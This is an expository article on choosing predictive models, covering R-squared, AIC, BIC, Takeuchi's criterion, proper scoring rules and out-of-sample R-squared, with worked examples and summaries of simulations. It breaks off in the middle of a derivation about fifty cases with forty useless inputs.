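# Comparing flexible predictive models: the limits of AIC and R-squared, and what out-of-sample accuracy adds

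## Three kinds of error and the scores built on them

A predictive model is a rule that estimates an unknown quantity, the outcome, from known quantities, its inputs. For example, it might estimate the sale price of a house from its size, age and location. People who need predictions usually fit several models to the same data and then try to choose the one that will predict new cases best. The two scores they use most often, R-squared and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), are calculated from the data used to fit the models. Choosing by these scores can lead to the wrong model. A model of house prices with an R-squared of 0.95, for instance, may predict the prices in a new batch of sales less accurately than a model with an R-squared of 0.85.

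Most models contain parameters, which are numbers estimated from data. A straight line has two, its slope and its intercept. Fitting a model means choosing parameter values that bring its predictions close to the outcomes in a set of known cases, called the training data. The standard method for numerical outcomes, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes. But outcomes also vary for reasons that the inputs do not capture. For example, two houses with identical recorded features can still sell for different prices. Statisticians call this leftover variation noise. A model overfits when its parameters have adjusted to the noise in the training data, which will not recur in new cases, as well as to the underlying pattern.

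The risk is greatest with flexible models, whose form adapts to the data. The best-known examples are neural networks and forests (averages of many decision trees). Splines (smooth curves pieced together from short polynomials) and nearest-neighbour rules (which average the outcomes of the most similar training cases) are also flexible.

### A polynomial of rising degree

*Evaluating Statistical Models* (Shalizi, 2019) illustrates overfitting with a single input. Shalizi generated twenty points from the parabola y = 7x² − 0.5x, added noise with a variance of 1, and fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 9, as if the true curve were unknown. The error on the twenty points goes down as the degree goes up. An extra term cannot make the best fit worse, because every polynomial of degree 4, for example, is also a polynomial of degree 5 whose x⁵ coefficient is zero. At degree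 19 the curve would pass through all twenty points.

Shalizi then drew twenty thousand more points from the same source and scored the ten old curves on them without refitting. The parabola did best. Degrees 0 and 1 did worse because they were too stiff to follow the bend. The curves above degree 2 had fit the original points notably better than the parabola, but on the new points they were so much worse that the chart needs a logarithmic axis. Anyone who chose by fit to the original points would have taken degree 9. Shalizi notes that the same thing happens when choosing the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour rule or the variables in a linear regression.

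### Training error, same-input error and new-input error

"Error" has meant two things so far, and there is a third. Suppose there are n training cases, with inputs xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, and write f̂(x) for the fitted model's prediction at input x. The training error is the average error on the training cases themselves. For squared error it is

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²

Now imagine going back to exactly the same inputs and measuring the outcomes again. The pattern stays as it was and the noise comes out differently. If ỹᵢ is the fresh outcome at xᵢ, and E stands for the average over the play of chance, then

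same-input error = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² ]

In-sample error, the expected error on new outcomes at the same values of x, is the natural measure for a designed experiment, such as one where a chemist sets the oven to the same ten temperatures every time. Rigon's lecture slides, *Optimism, Conflicts, and Trade-offs*, use it in a polynomial example with thirty points from "yesterday" and thirty outcomes from "tomorrow" at the same values of x. A polynomial with thirty coefficients runs through all of yesterday's points, so its training error is zero, but a polynomial of degree 5 has the lowest expected error on tomorrow's outcomes.

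Most predictions concern cases whose inputs are new as well. Rigon's second example is a cholesterol drug given to 164 men, with each man's compliance with the treatment as the input. Nobody set the compliance in advance, and the next patient will bring a value of his own. If (x₀, y₀) is a fresh case from the same population,

new-input error = E[ (y₀ − f̂(x₀))² ]

The last two formulas can give very different errors, even though they look similar. The model was fitted to a measured outcome at each training input, but its prediction at a new input depends on the surrounding training points, and a curve that wriggles between those points can be badly off there. Shalizi's twenty thousand points had new inputs, so the error on them was new-input error.

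Neither quantity can fall below the variance of the noise, since even the true curve misses each new outcome by that outcome's noise. Training error can fall below it, and reaches zero if the model is flexible enough. Optimism is the amount by which training error understates the error we want to estimate.

Statisticians generally use "in-sample prediction error" to mean the same-input error, not the training error. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give formulas for the same-input error and E, and note that the two are usually called in-sample and out-of-sample prediction error. Other writers call them fixed-design and random-design error. But Shalizi and many others use "in-sample error" for the training error, so a reader has to check the formula to know which is meant. There is a smaller ambiguity in E, which may be an average over fresh cases only,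 for the one model in hand, or also over all the training sets that might have come up, in which case it describes the fitting method more than the fitted model. The course notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* distinguish these two averages and warn that authors use the names inconsistently.

There are two notions of prediction error partly for historical reasons. As Curth (2024) observes in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, much of the statistics literature developed around the same-input setting, whereas machine learning is almost exclusively interested in new inputs. The classical scores are built on same-input error. Rosset and Tibshirani think the new-input setting is the realistic one for most prediction problems.

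### R-squared, AIC and BIC

R-squared is the share of the outcomes' variance that a model accounts for in the data it is scored on. Let RSS be the residual sum of squares, which is n times the training error, and let TSS be the total sum of squares, the squared distances of the outcomes from their own mean, added up. Then

R-squared = 1 − RSS/TSS

People usually quote R-squared on the training data, where it is only the training error, reversed and rescaled so that 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no better than predicting the mean for everyone. In Shalizi's example, the true parabola accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in y (the signal variance is 98.25 and the noise variance is 1), which leaves about one percentage point of R-squared for distinguishing the good curve from the terrible ones.

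Adjusted R-squared divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, meaning the number of cases less the number of fitted coefficients:

adjusted R-squared = 1 − [RSS/(n − p)] / [TSS/(n − 1)]

Here p counts the coefficients, including the intercept. An extra coefficient now raises the score only if the drop in the residual sum of squares more than offsets the increase in p. The formula reflects the variance of the noise relative to the variance of the outcomes. It leaves out the error from estimating the coefficients, so it does not estimate any kind of prediction error. Shalizi plots both versions for the ten polynomials and judges neither a good way to select a model.

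AIC and its relatives start from the likelihood. They need a model that supplies a whole probability distribution for each outcome and not just a single predicted number. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred (for continuous outcomes, a probability density), and the log-likelihood is its logarithm, which for independent cases is a sum with one term per case. If the noise is Gaussian, that is, follows the bell curve, with variance σ², then

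log-likelihood = −(n/2) ln(2πσ²) − RSS/(2σ²)

Only RSS depends on the shape of the fitted curve, so under Gaussian noise the curve with the highest likelihood is the least-squares curve. The best-fitting value of σ² is RSS/n, and putting it in gives

−2 × maximized log-likelihood = n ln(RSS/n) + n(1 + ln 2π)

The last term is the same for every model of the same outcomes, and comparisons can ignore it. The three criteria are then

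AIC = −2 × maximized log-likelihood + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 × maximized log-likelihood + k ln n

where k is the number of fitted parameters, with the noise variance counted as one of them. Lower is better for all three. For a polynomial k is easy to count; for a forest or a nearest-neighbour rule it is not obvious what to count.

Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in a 1973 paper and set it out formally in 1974 as a way to choose the size of a model. De Leeuw's introduction to the 1973 paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (2011), gives choosing the degree of a polynomial as one standard form of this problem. AIC estimates, on the log-likelihood scale, how well the fitted model would predict new outcomes at the same inputs, and its 2k term corrects for the optimism of the fit. Rosset and Tibshirani place AIC among the methods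 for this same-input setting, and the course notes *Estimating Error* also present it as a correction that turns training error into an estimate of same-input error. The notes divide the whole expression by n. According to them, some books and programs also reverse the sign, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing AIC values from different software.

AICc estimates the same quantity as AIC, with a correction for small samples. The formula above is for linear models with Gaussian noise. The correction is negligible when n is large relative to k² and grows without limit as k approaches n.

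BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, reflects how probable a model is, given that one of the candidates is true. It does not estimate prediction error. In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) noted that maximum likelihood always selects the largest candidate model, such as the polynomial of highest degree. Schwarz instead gave each candidate a prior probability of being the true model and asked which would be most probable given the data. In large samples, the leading terms of the answer are the maximized log-likelihood minus ½ k ln n, and the prior probabilities affect only a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Multiplying the leading terms by −2 gives BIC. Because ln n exceeds 2 when there are eight or more cases, BIC then penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC does.

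These formulas can diverge considerably on the same fit. In an example with twenty cases and a total sum of squares of 100, a straight line leaves a residual sum of squares of 40 and a degree-6 polynomial leaves 22. The line has three parameters and the polynomial eight, including the noise variance.

| Score | Straight line | Degree 6 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.00 | 1.10 | Degree 6 |
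| R-squared | 0.60 | 0.78 | Degree 6 |
| Adjusted R-squared | 0.578 | 0.678 | Degree 6 |
| AIC (constant dropped) | 19.86 | 17.91 | Degree 6 |
| AICc (constant dropped) | 21.36 | 31.00 | Straight line |
| BIC (constant dropped) | 22.85 | 25.87 | Straight line |

Every row uses the same two residual sums and differs only in its penalty for the five extra parameters. The table cannot show which curve will be closer to the next case.

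### Data kept out of the fit

The alternative is to score the models on cases that weren't used to fit them, as Shalizi did with the twenty thousand points. Held-out data are cases that the analyst keeps out of the fitting and uses only for scoring. A validation set is held-out data for choosing among models. A test set is held-out data used once, to score the model already chosen; Rigon advises keeping it in a "vault" until the end. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, often five or ten, scores each part with a model fitted to the others, and averages the results. If the split is random, the held-out cases have their own inputs, so these methods estimate new-input error, whereas AIC estimates same-input error.

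## Settling the purpose, the loss and the scale

Before scoring any models, an analyst has to decide what the model will be used for, how heavily to penalize each kind of error, and on what scale to measure the errors. Any of these decisions can change which model ranks first, even with the same data and candidates.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates two uses of a statistical model. Explanatory modelling tests a causal theory, so the model should match the process that produced the outcomes as closely as possible. Predictive modelling estimates the outcomes of new cases, so the model only needs to be accurate on those cases. Researchers often confuse the two. Shmueli's examples include an ecology article that tried to measure "predictive power" with R-squared, and an information-systems article that compared several models' predictive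 power by their adjusted R-squared on the training data.

The purpose affects which inputs belong in the model. This month's oil price may help explain this month's airfares, but forecasters can't use it to predict them because they don't know it in advance. Similarly, the barrel affects a wine's quality, but its characteristics don't help someone predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

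It is less obvious that a true model can predict worse than a false one. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

expected error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

Bias is the gap between the true value and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Estimation variance is how much the prediction varies between training sets. Someone who wants an explanation tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants predictions tries to reduce the total error from both and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

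Shmueli's appendix gives the exact condition for linear regression. Suppose the outcome really depends on two inputs and the analyst leaves the second one out. Added up over the training inputs, this removes σ² of estimation variance, where σ² is the noise variance. It adds β²S of squared bias, where β is the true coefficient of the omitted input and S is the sum of squares of that input after removing whatever the first input accounts for. The smaller, false model therefore predicts better whenever

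σ² > β²S

For example, suppose the noise variance is 1, the coefficient is 0.2, and the two inputs are uncorrelated, with the second having a variance of 1. Then S is about equal to the number of cases, so the models break even at about 25 cases. The false model predicts better on average with 20 cases, and the true model does with 100. Noisy data, weak effects, correlated inputs and small samples all favour leaving out an input that has a real effect.

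### Consistency and efficiency

Statisticians have a formal property for each purpose. Zhang, Yang and Ding, in *Information criteria for model selection*, define them as follows. A selection method is consistent if

P(selected model = true model) → 1 as n → ∞

where the true model is the smallest candidate that contains the real process. A method is efficient if

(excess error of the selected model) / (lowest excess error of any candidate) → 1 as n → ∞

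where excess error is the error above the noise variance. Consistency only makes sense if the true model is among the candidates. Efficiency does not need a true candidate.

BIC is consistent, but AIC is not. Adding one useless parameter to a true model improves the fit slightly by chance, and in large samples the drop in −2 × log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC's penalty for the parameter is 2, and the drop exceeds 2 about 16 per cent of the time, however much data there is. BIC's penalty is ln n, which the drop exceeds about 3 per cent of the time with 100 cases and about 0.2 per cent of the time with 10,000. Nishii proved in 1984 that, in general, consistency requires the penalty per parameter to grow without limit, but more slowly than n (cited in *The Pivotal Information Criterion*, 2026).

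*Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism* (2026) reports how often this happens in simulations. A Lévy walk is a random path, used to describe animal movement, in which most moves are short and a few are very long. The candidate models differed in how many earlier moves could influence the next one. AIC chose a model with too much memory 21–25 per cent of the time, at every length from 250 to 16,000 moves. The figure is above 16 per cent because there were several oversized models among the candidates. Cross-validation chose too much memory 28–35 per cent of the time, and BIC at most 0.5 per cent. BIC recovered the correct amount of memory in 78 per cent of the simulated walkers, and in the rest it chose too little, missing an effect too weak to detect. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) likewise warns that BIC can need a lot of data to select the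 true model.

Whether AIC or BIC is efficient depends on the candidate models. If none of them is true but larger ones approximate the truth increasingly well, AIC is efficient and BIC is not, because BIC's heavier penalty makes it select models that are too small. If one of them is true, BIC is efficient, and AIC is neither consistent nor efficient when more than one candidate contains the real process.

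Zhang and colleagues list "AIC for prediction, BIC for explanation" among misleading folklores. The rule comes from the different ways the two criteria were derived, which Shmueli also stresses, but it doesn't account for sample size or whether a true model is among the candidates. If a process has a few strong effects and hundreds of tiny ones, a small model chosen by BIC may predict best at the available sample size, even though it is false. AIC is safer in the worst case, because BIC's error can be arbitrarily many times AIC's, but not the reverse. Yang proved in 2005 that, under fairly general conditions, no consistent method can have AIC's worst-case guarantee. For prediction, Zhang and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to choose between the two criteria, or using a newer criterion that adapts to the situation.

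### A simulation in which BIC beat held-out error

These theorems mostly concern models with a modest, countable number of parameters. McInerney and Burke (2024), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, tested the criteria on small neural networks, and their results are the strongest case for choosing a flexible model by an information criterion instead of held-out error.

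McInerney and Burke used networks with a single hidden layer, a row of nodes that each apply a curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs. They generated data from a known network with three inputs and three hidden nodes, which has 16 parameters, then added ten irrelevant inputs and searched for the right architecture. They started with ten hidden nodes and all thirteen inputs. They first chose the number of nodes, then dropped inputs one at a time, and finally tried small additions and removals.

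The search was run with three scores: AIC, BIC, and squared error on a validation set a fifth of the size of the training set. The validation cases were extra data, so the held-out method had more cases than AIC and BIC did. The experiment was repeated 1,000 times at each of three sample sizes, and the error of each chosen network was measured on a fresh test set.

| Training cases | Score used | Found the true architecture | Median parameters | Median test error |
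|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | AIC | 0% | 144 | 2.29 |
| 250 | BIC | 43% | 16 | 0.86 |
| 250 | Validation error | 1% | 27 | 1.30 |
| 500 | AIC | 0% | 144 | 1.03 |
| 500 | BIC | 85% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 500 | Validation error | 0% | 37 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | AIC | 0% | 141 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | BIC | 99% | 16 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | Validation error | 0% | 34 | 0.57 |

(The paper gives the noise variance as 0.7, which cannot be right if test errors are as low as 0.53. It is probably the standard deviation, which would put the floor at 0.49.)

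BIC was clearly the best criterion for finding the structure. For prediction, its lead was large at 250 cases but had almost vanished by 1,000, where validation error selected networks with twice as many parameters and nearly the same test error. AIC did badly at both, even though Akaike derived it for prediction. It selected networks nearly as large as the biggest starting network, which has 151 parameters. AIC's correction assumes many cases per parameter, and 144 parameters for 250 cases is far from that. McInerney and Burke did not try AICc, whose linear-model formula would have added a further penalty of about 407 for a network of that size.

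The conditions suited BIC. The true network was one of the candidates, it was small, and its effects were strong, so in theory BIC should succeed. The validation-set method it was compared with was also weak. At 250 training cases, the validation set had only 50 cases, and the search used the same 50 to compare dozens of networks, so it could select a network that fit them by chance. Cross-validation would have used the data better, but McInerney and Burke did not include it in this comparison.

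They also ran a simulation in which the data came from a formula with a squared term and a product of three inputs, rather than from a network. At 250 cases, the networks chosen by BIC had a median test error of 2.12, against 0.73 for a stepwise regression whose list of possible terms included the right ones. At 1,000 cases, the errors were 0.30 and 0.28. They did not run AIC or validation error in this simulation, so it doesn't show whether BIC still beats held-out error when no candidate is true, which is the more common situation with real data. In their real example, 625 Airbnb listings in Dublin, the network chosen by BIC had a test error of 0.25, against 0.48 for the full network, but they did not compare it with a network chosen on held-out data either.

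The architecture may matter less if the training itself guards against overfitting. A common safeguard is early stopping, which halts the fitting when error on a validation set stops improving. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) reports simulations in which, with early stopping, validation error hardly depended on the architecture once the network was flexible enough. McInerney and Burke's BIC-chosen networks did predict better than a full network trained with early stopping, but they had ten useless inputs to remove and a small true network to find. Someone who uses a large network with early stopping and has no interest in its structure has less to gain from BIC.

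### Choosing the loss

A loss function measures how bad a single wrong prediction is. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is squared error, which counts one miss of 10 as heavily as a hundred misses of 1. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. For absolute error, which is the size of the miss, it is the median. So one model can be best under squared error and another under absolute error, because the first estimates the mean and the second the median.

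For yes-or-no outcomes, many models give a probability p that the answer is yes. Write y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The common losses are

0-1 loss = 1 if p falls on the wrong side of 0.5, and 0 otherwise

absolute error = |p − y|

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Lower is better for all four. Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.7, and compare a timid forecast, an honest one and an overconfident one by their average loss:

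| Forecast | 0-1 loss | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.496 | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 1.389 |

0-1 loss gives all three forecasts the same score, because each predicts "yes". Absolute error favours the overconfident forecast. Only the Brier score and the log score favour the honest one, whatever the true probability q. For a forecast probability p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. The expected log score is also smallest at p = q. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper score.

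The two proper scores treat confident mistakes differently. The Brier score of a single forecast is at most 1, while the log score has no upper limit, so one forecast of 0.0001 for something that then happens can make a model's average much worse. AIC uses the log score, because for independent yes-or-no outcomes its −2 × log-likelihood term is twice the sum of the log scores on the training data.

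Galyardt and Goldin (2015), in *Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance*, show that a poorly chosen loss can hide differences between models. They wanted to predict whether a student using tutoring software would answer the next question correctly. In their example, a student gets one question wrong and the next one right. Under 0-1 loss, a model that gave probabilities of a correct answer of 0.48 and 0.52 scores the same as a model that gave 0.1 and 0.9.

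To test the scores, Galyardt and Goldin simulated 300 datasets of 3,500 students each, using three different accounts of how students learn. On every dataset they fitted seven logistic regressions, which are linear models adapted to yes-or-no outcomes. The seven differed in how they summarized a student's past answers, and most gave more weight to recent ones. They then ranked the models by AIC and by five-part cross-validation, once with 0-1 loss and once with absolute error.

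One older model weights all past answers equally. Under the simplest account of learning, cross-validation with 0-1 loss ranked it first in about 40 per cent of the datasets and sixth in another 40 per cent, while AIC and cross-validation with absolute error ranked it sixth every time. The rankings from those two methods differed only in which of two very similar models came first. The 0-1 rankings were also erratic under the second account, but matched the others under the third, in which some students gave long runs of wrong answers.

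Galyardt and Goldin conclude that AIC is better than cross-validation with 0-1 loss. Their evidence is more against 0-1 loss than against using held-out data, since cross-validation with absolute error mostly agreed with AIC. It also doesn't show that AIC works for flexible models. Each dataset had around 140,000 answers and the regressions had at most about 150 parameters, so AIC and cross-validation ought to agree. Absolute error is not a proper score, so its good results here do not make it a safe default. Their real data, from 4,138 students, had too little data on many skills for cross-validation across students, so they relied on AIC alone there.

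A proper score is a good default when the forecasts may serve several uses. If they serve only one decision, the loss should reflect the harm each kind of error does. For example, if missing a disease does far more harm than a needless second test, the average loss per patient is a better score than any of the four above. Shmueli points out that a model can be poor at classifying cases as yes or no and still rank them adequately, which may be all that a marketing department needs.

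### Choosing the scale

Even after squared error is chosen as the loss, which model does better can depend on the scale of the outcome. Suppose the outcomes are 1, 10 and 100. Model A predicts 2, 20 and 100, and model B predicts 1, 10 and 80. Model A has the smaller total squared error on the original scale, but model B has the smaller total on the log scale.

| Outcome | A predicts | A's squared error | A's squared log₂ error | B predicts | B's squared error | B's squared log₂ error |
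|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 101 | 2 | | 400 | 0.10 |

On the raw scale, A has the lower total squared error, 101 against 400. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of two, B has the lower total, 0.10 against 2. The ranking changes because raw error measures differences and log error measures ratios. B's miss of 20 on the largest outcome outweighs all the other raw errors combined. But it is a shortfall of only 20 per cent, so it adds far less to the log total than A's two doublings.

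Whether to use the raw or the log scale depends on the purpose of the predictions. If the aim is to budget for the total of the repair bills, the raw scale is right, because a miss of 20 on the largest bill matters more than a miss of 10 on a small one. If each customer wants a quote that is close in percentage terms, the log scale is better. People who fit trend curves to measures of AI capability also disagree about which scale to use.

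The scale also changes which prediction is best. If an outcome is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 50.5 when error is measured on the raw scale and 10 when it is measured on the log scale. If a model is fitted to logarithms and its predictions are converted back, they will therefore tend to be too low when scored by raw squared error, even if the model predicts the logarithms well.

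AIC also depends on the units of the outcome, because its likelihood is a probability density. The AIC of a model of y is therefore not directly comparable with the AIC of a model of ln y. Adding 2 Σ ln yᵢ to the AIC of the log model puts both on the scale of y.

### R-squared on new cases

Squared errors are hard to interpret without knowing how much the outcome varies, which is why people like R-squared. There is a version for new cases. Let ȳ be the mean outcome in the training data, and let the sums run over the held-out cases:

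out-of-sample R-squared = 1 − Σ (yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))² / Σ (yⱼ − ȳ)²

*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) describes out-of-sample R² as a comparison between the model and a rule that predicts the training mean for everyone. A value of 0.3 means that the model's squared error is 30 per cent lower than that of the mean. The maximum is 1 and there is no lower limit. A negative value means that the mean predicts better than the model.

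R-squared on the training data cannot be negative for a least-squares regression with an intercept, because the regression could always fit a flat line at the mean. On new cases, R-squared can be negative. Every estimated coefficient contains some error, and if the inputs carry little information, these errors can worsen the predictions more than the inputs improve them.

Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, calculates how much information is enough. The setting is linear regression with cross-validation that leaves out one case at a time. With n cases and p inputs, the expected out-of-sample R-squared is positive only if the inputs account for at least this share of the outcome's variance in the population:

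1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (p + 1) / [(p + 1) + (n − p − 1)D]

D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly the cases are spread over the input values. It equals 1 for a perfectly balanced design and falls when a few cases sit far from the rest. With 100 cases, 10 inputs and D = 1, the threshold is about 12 per cent. For a design with skewed and correlated inputs, Tipton finds D of about 0.55, which raises the threshold to about 19 per cent. With that design, a regression on inputs that truly account for 15 per cent of the variance would be expected to predict less accurately than the mean.

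Tipton applies the formulas to a published study that used smartphone behaviour to predict the personality of 624 people. Before any analysis of the outcomes, the formulas indicate that least squares could not be expected to predict better than the mean, but that ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, could. A low or negative out-of-sample R-squared may therefore reflect a small or lopsided study rather than a weak relationship.

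The scale also affects which model has the higher out-of-sample R-squared. If the training data had the same mean as the three outcomes in the example above, on both the raw and log scales, model A's would be 0.98 on the raw scale and 0.91 on the log scale. Model B's would be 0.93 and 0.995.

The baseline for out-of-sample R-squared needs as much care as the scale. Some software uses the mean of the held-out outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance, instead of the training mean. Suppose the training outcomes average 10, the held-out outcomes are 18, 20 and 22, and a model predicts 15 for all of them. Its out-of-sample R-squared is 0.73 against the training mean and −9.4 against the held-out mean. The first figure shows that the model partly caught the rise from one period to the next, and the second shows that it could not tell the three new cases apart.

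## How R-squared and AIC come to prefer a worse predictor

R-squared never goes down when a least-squares model gains a parameter, even if the parameter doesn't improve predictions on new cases. AIC adds a penalty for each parameter, but the penalty is accurate only when the cases far outnumber the parameters. With enough parameters, both scores can favour a model that predicts worse than using the average for every case.

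### Why R-squared never falls

Two models are nested when the smaller one is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero. The larger model fits the training data at least as well as the smaller one, as with the polynomials of rising degree. Since the total sum of squares is the same for both, the larger model's R-squared cannot be lower. This holds only if both models use the same cases. Software often drops cases that lack a value for the extra input, and then R-squared can fall.

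There is an exact formula for the gain from one extra input. Let rᵢ be the smaller model's miss on case i, and let zᵢ be the part of the new input that the existing inputs cannot account for. Then

drop in RSS = (Σ zᵢrᵢ)² / Σ zᵢ²

Adding an input leaves the residual sum of squares (RSS) unchanged only if the input is exactly uncorrelated with the model's residuals, which almost never happens by chance. If the noise is Gaussian, a useless input lowers the RSS by a fraction 1/(n − p) on average, where n is the number of cases and p is the number of coefficients already in the model. That is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 cases and 5 coefficients, but 10 per cent with 50 cases and 40 coefficients.

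Adjusted R-squared is a weak safeguard against useless inputs. It rises whenever an added input's coefficient is larger in absolute value than its standard error, which happens about 32 per cent of the time even when the input is useless.

### Where AIC's penalty comes from

AIC corrects the training log-likelihood for optimism. In the simplest case, n outcomes come from a normal distribution with a known variance of 1, and its mean μ is the only parameter to estimate. The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the average outcome, ȳ. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of any candidate mean is minus half the sum of the outcomes' squared distances from it.

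On the training outcomes, ȳ fits better than the true mean does:

Σ (yᵢ − μ)² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − μ)²

The variance of ȳ is 1/n, so the last term averages 1. The log-likelihood is therefore ½ higher at ȳ than at μ on average, because ȳ is fitted to the noise in these particular outcomes.

On fresh outcomes, ȳ fits worse on average than the true mean μ. The squared distances from μ add up to n on average, while those from ȳ add up to n + 1, because the estimation error in ȳ adds an average of 1/n to each one. The log-likelihood is therefore ½ lower on average at ȳ than at μ.

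On average, the true mean fits the training outcomes and fresh ones equally well. Compared with the true mean, ȳ has an average log-likelihood ½ higher on the training outcomes and ½ lower on fresh ones, so its training log-likelihood overstates its log-likelihood on fresh outcomes by an average of ½ + ½ = 1.

With k parameters, the same thing happens k times, because the log-likelihood of a well-behaved model is close to a quadratic near its peak, and that quadratic splits into k independent directions. Each direction adds ½ from the training data and ½ from fresh data, so the total correction is k. Kitagawa (2025) derives it this way in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, and *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) also obtains it as the sum of two terms of k/2. AIC multiplies the corrected log-likelihood by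 −2, so subtracting k becomes adding 2k.

Kitagawa's derivation has a third term between the two halves, the difference in the true parameters' log-likelihood on the training outcomes and on fresh ones. It averages zero, but its variance grows with n, so a single AIC value is a noisy estimate. Models of the same outcomes share most of this noise, so it largely cancels when we subtract one AIC from another.

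### A check by simulation, and Takeuchi's penalty

The tutorial *Understanding AIC* (2025) tests the 2k rule by simulation. Each run generates a training set and a test set of equal size, fits regressions with one to five coefficients, and computes −2 × log-likelihood on both sets. The noise variance is fixed at 1 in the likelihood, so only the coefficients count as parameters. The simulation averages the gap between test and training scores over 10,000 runs.

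| Fitted coefficients | AIC's correction | Gap with 20 cases | Gap with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.40 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.40 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.73 | 8.38 |

The tutorial concludes that the gap is roughly twice the number of parameters. But the larger models fall further short of that with 100 cases than with 20, although the approximation should be better with more cases. This happens because of an error in the setup. The code gives the outcomes a total variance of 1, and the two real inputs account for 0.18 of it, so the noise variance is 0.82, but the likelihood assumes it is 1. Models with three or more coefficients include both real inputs, and their gaps shrink in proportion to the noise variance. The test cases also have new inputs, which widens the gap, especially with 20 cases. Allowing for both effects gives expected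 gaps of 5.0, 6.7 and 8.4 for the last three rows at 100 cases. At 20 cases the two effects nearly cancel, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

So the penalty of one unit per parameter depends on the model being right about the noise. Kei Takeuchi worked out the general penalty in 1976:

TIC = −2 × maximized log-likelihood + 2 tr(I J⁻¹)

The matrix J measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the best parameter values, and the matrix I measures how much its slope there varies from case to case. The operator tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. In the simulation, each coefficient contributes 0.82 to the trace. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) explains that I equals J when the model is correct. The trace is then k, and Takeuchi's criterion becomes AIC.

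Kitagawa calculated what happens when a model assumes the wrong noise distribution. The model was a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, but the data came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. AIC's correction to the log-likelihood is 2, one for each parameter. The true optimism was 3.87 with 25 cases and 3.50 with 1,600, so more data did not remove the discrepancy. Takeuchi's formula gives 3.5, which is nearly right.

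But analysts have to estimate I and J from the same data. Kitagawa's estimates of the trace averaged only 2.59 with 25 cases and 3.17 with 100, because small samples tend to contain too few extreme values to reveal the heavy tails. This instability is a good reason to use AIC when the model is roughly right.

The mistake in Kitagawa's example often does little harm when we choose among ordinary regressions. The extra 1.5 comes entirely from the variance parameter, which every Gaussian regression has, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The mistake matters when the other model assumes a different noise distribution, or when the noise is larger for some inputs than for others.

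### The other conditions

AIC's derivation also assumes that the fitted parameters maximize the training likelihood. Ridge regression, early stopping and random forests do not maximize it, so the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of how much the model has fit noise.

The cases must be independent, given their inputs. Daily temperatures and repeated measurements of one patient violate this assumption because neighbouring outcomes share noise, which also causes problems for cross-validation.

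AIC's correction requires the likelihood to have a single rounded peak. Neural networks break this condition because, when the weight leading out of a hidden node is zero, the weights leading into it have no effect on the predictions, and the likelihood is flat in those directions. The correction can still work when the condition fails. The Laplace likelihood has a kink at each data point, and Takeuchi's formula cannot be computed for it, but Kitagawa finds that AIC's correction is reasonably accurate when a Laplace model is fitted to Laplace data.

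AIC also assumes that the candidate models are fixed in advance. *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) examines what happens when researchers build a model by choosing terms from a large library. AIC has a 16 per cent chance of accepting any single useless term, but if there are 20 independent useless terms to try, the chance that at least one of them lowers AIC is about 97 per cent. This chance approaches certainty as the library grows, so AIC almost always keeps a useless term from a large library.

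The last condition, that n is much larger than k, is the one most likely to fail for flexible models. For Gaussian regression we can calculate exactly how much this matters.

### Fifty cases and forty useless inputs

Suppose there are n = 50 cases whose outcomes are pure noise with variance 1. An analyst fits a least-squares regression with an intercept and q inputs, all drawn from bell curves and all unrelated to the outcome. The best possible prediction is the true mean, and any input the analyst adds can only make predictions worse. The expected values are

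R-squared = q/(n − 1)

training error = (n − q − 1)/n

same-input error = (n + q + 1)/n

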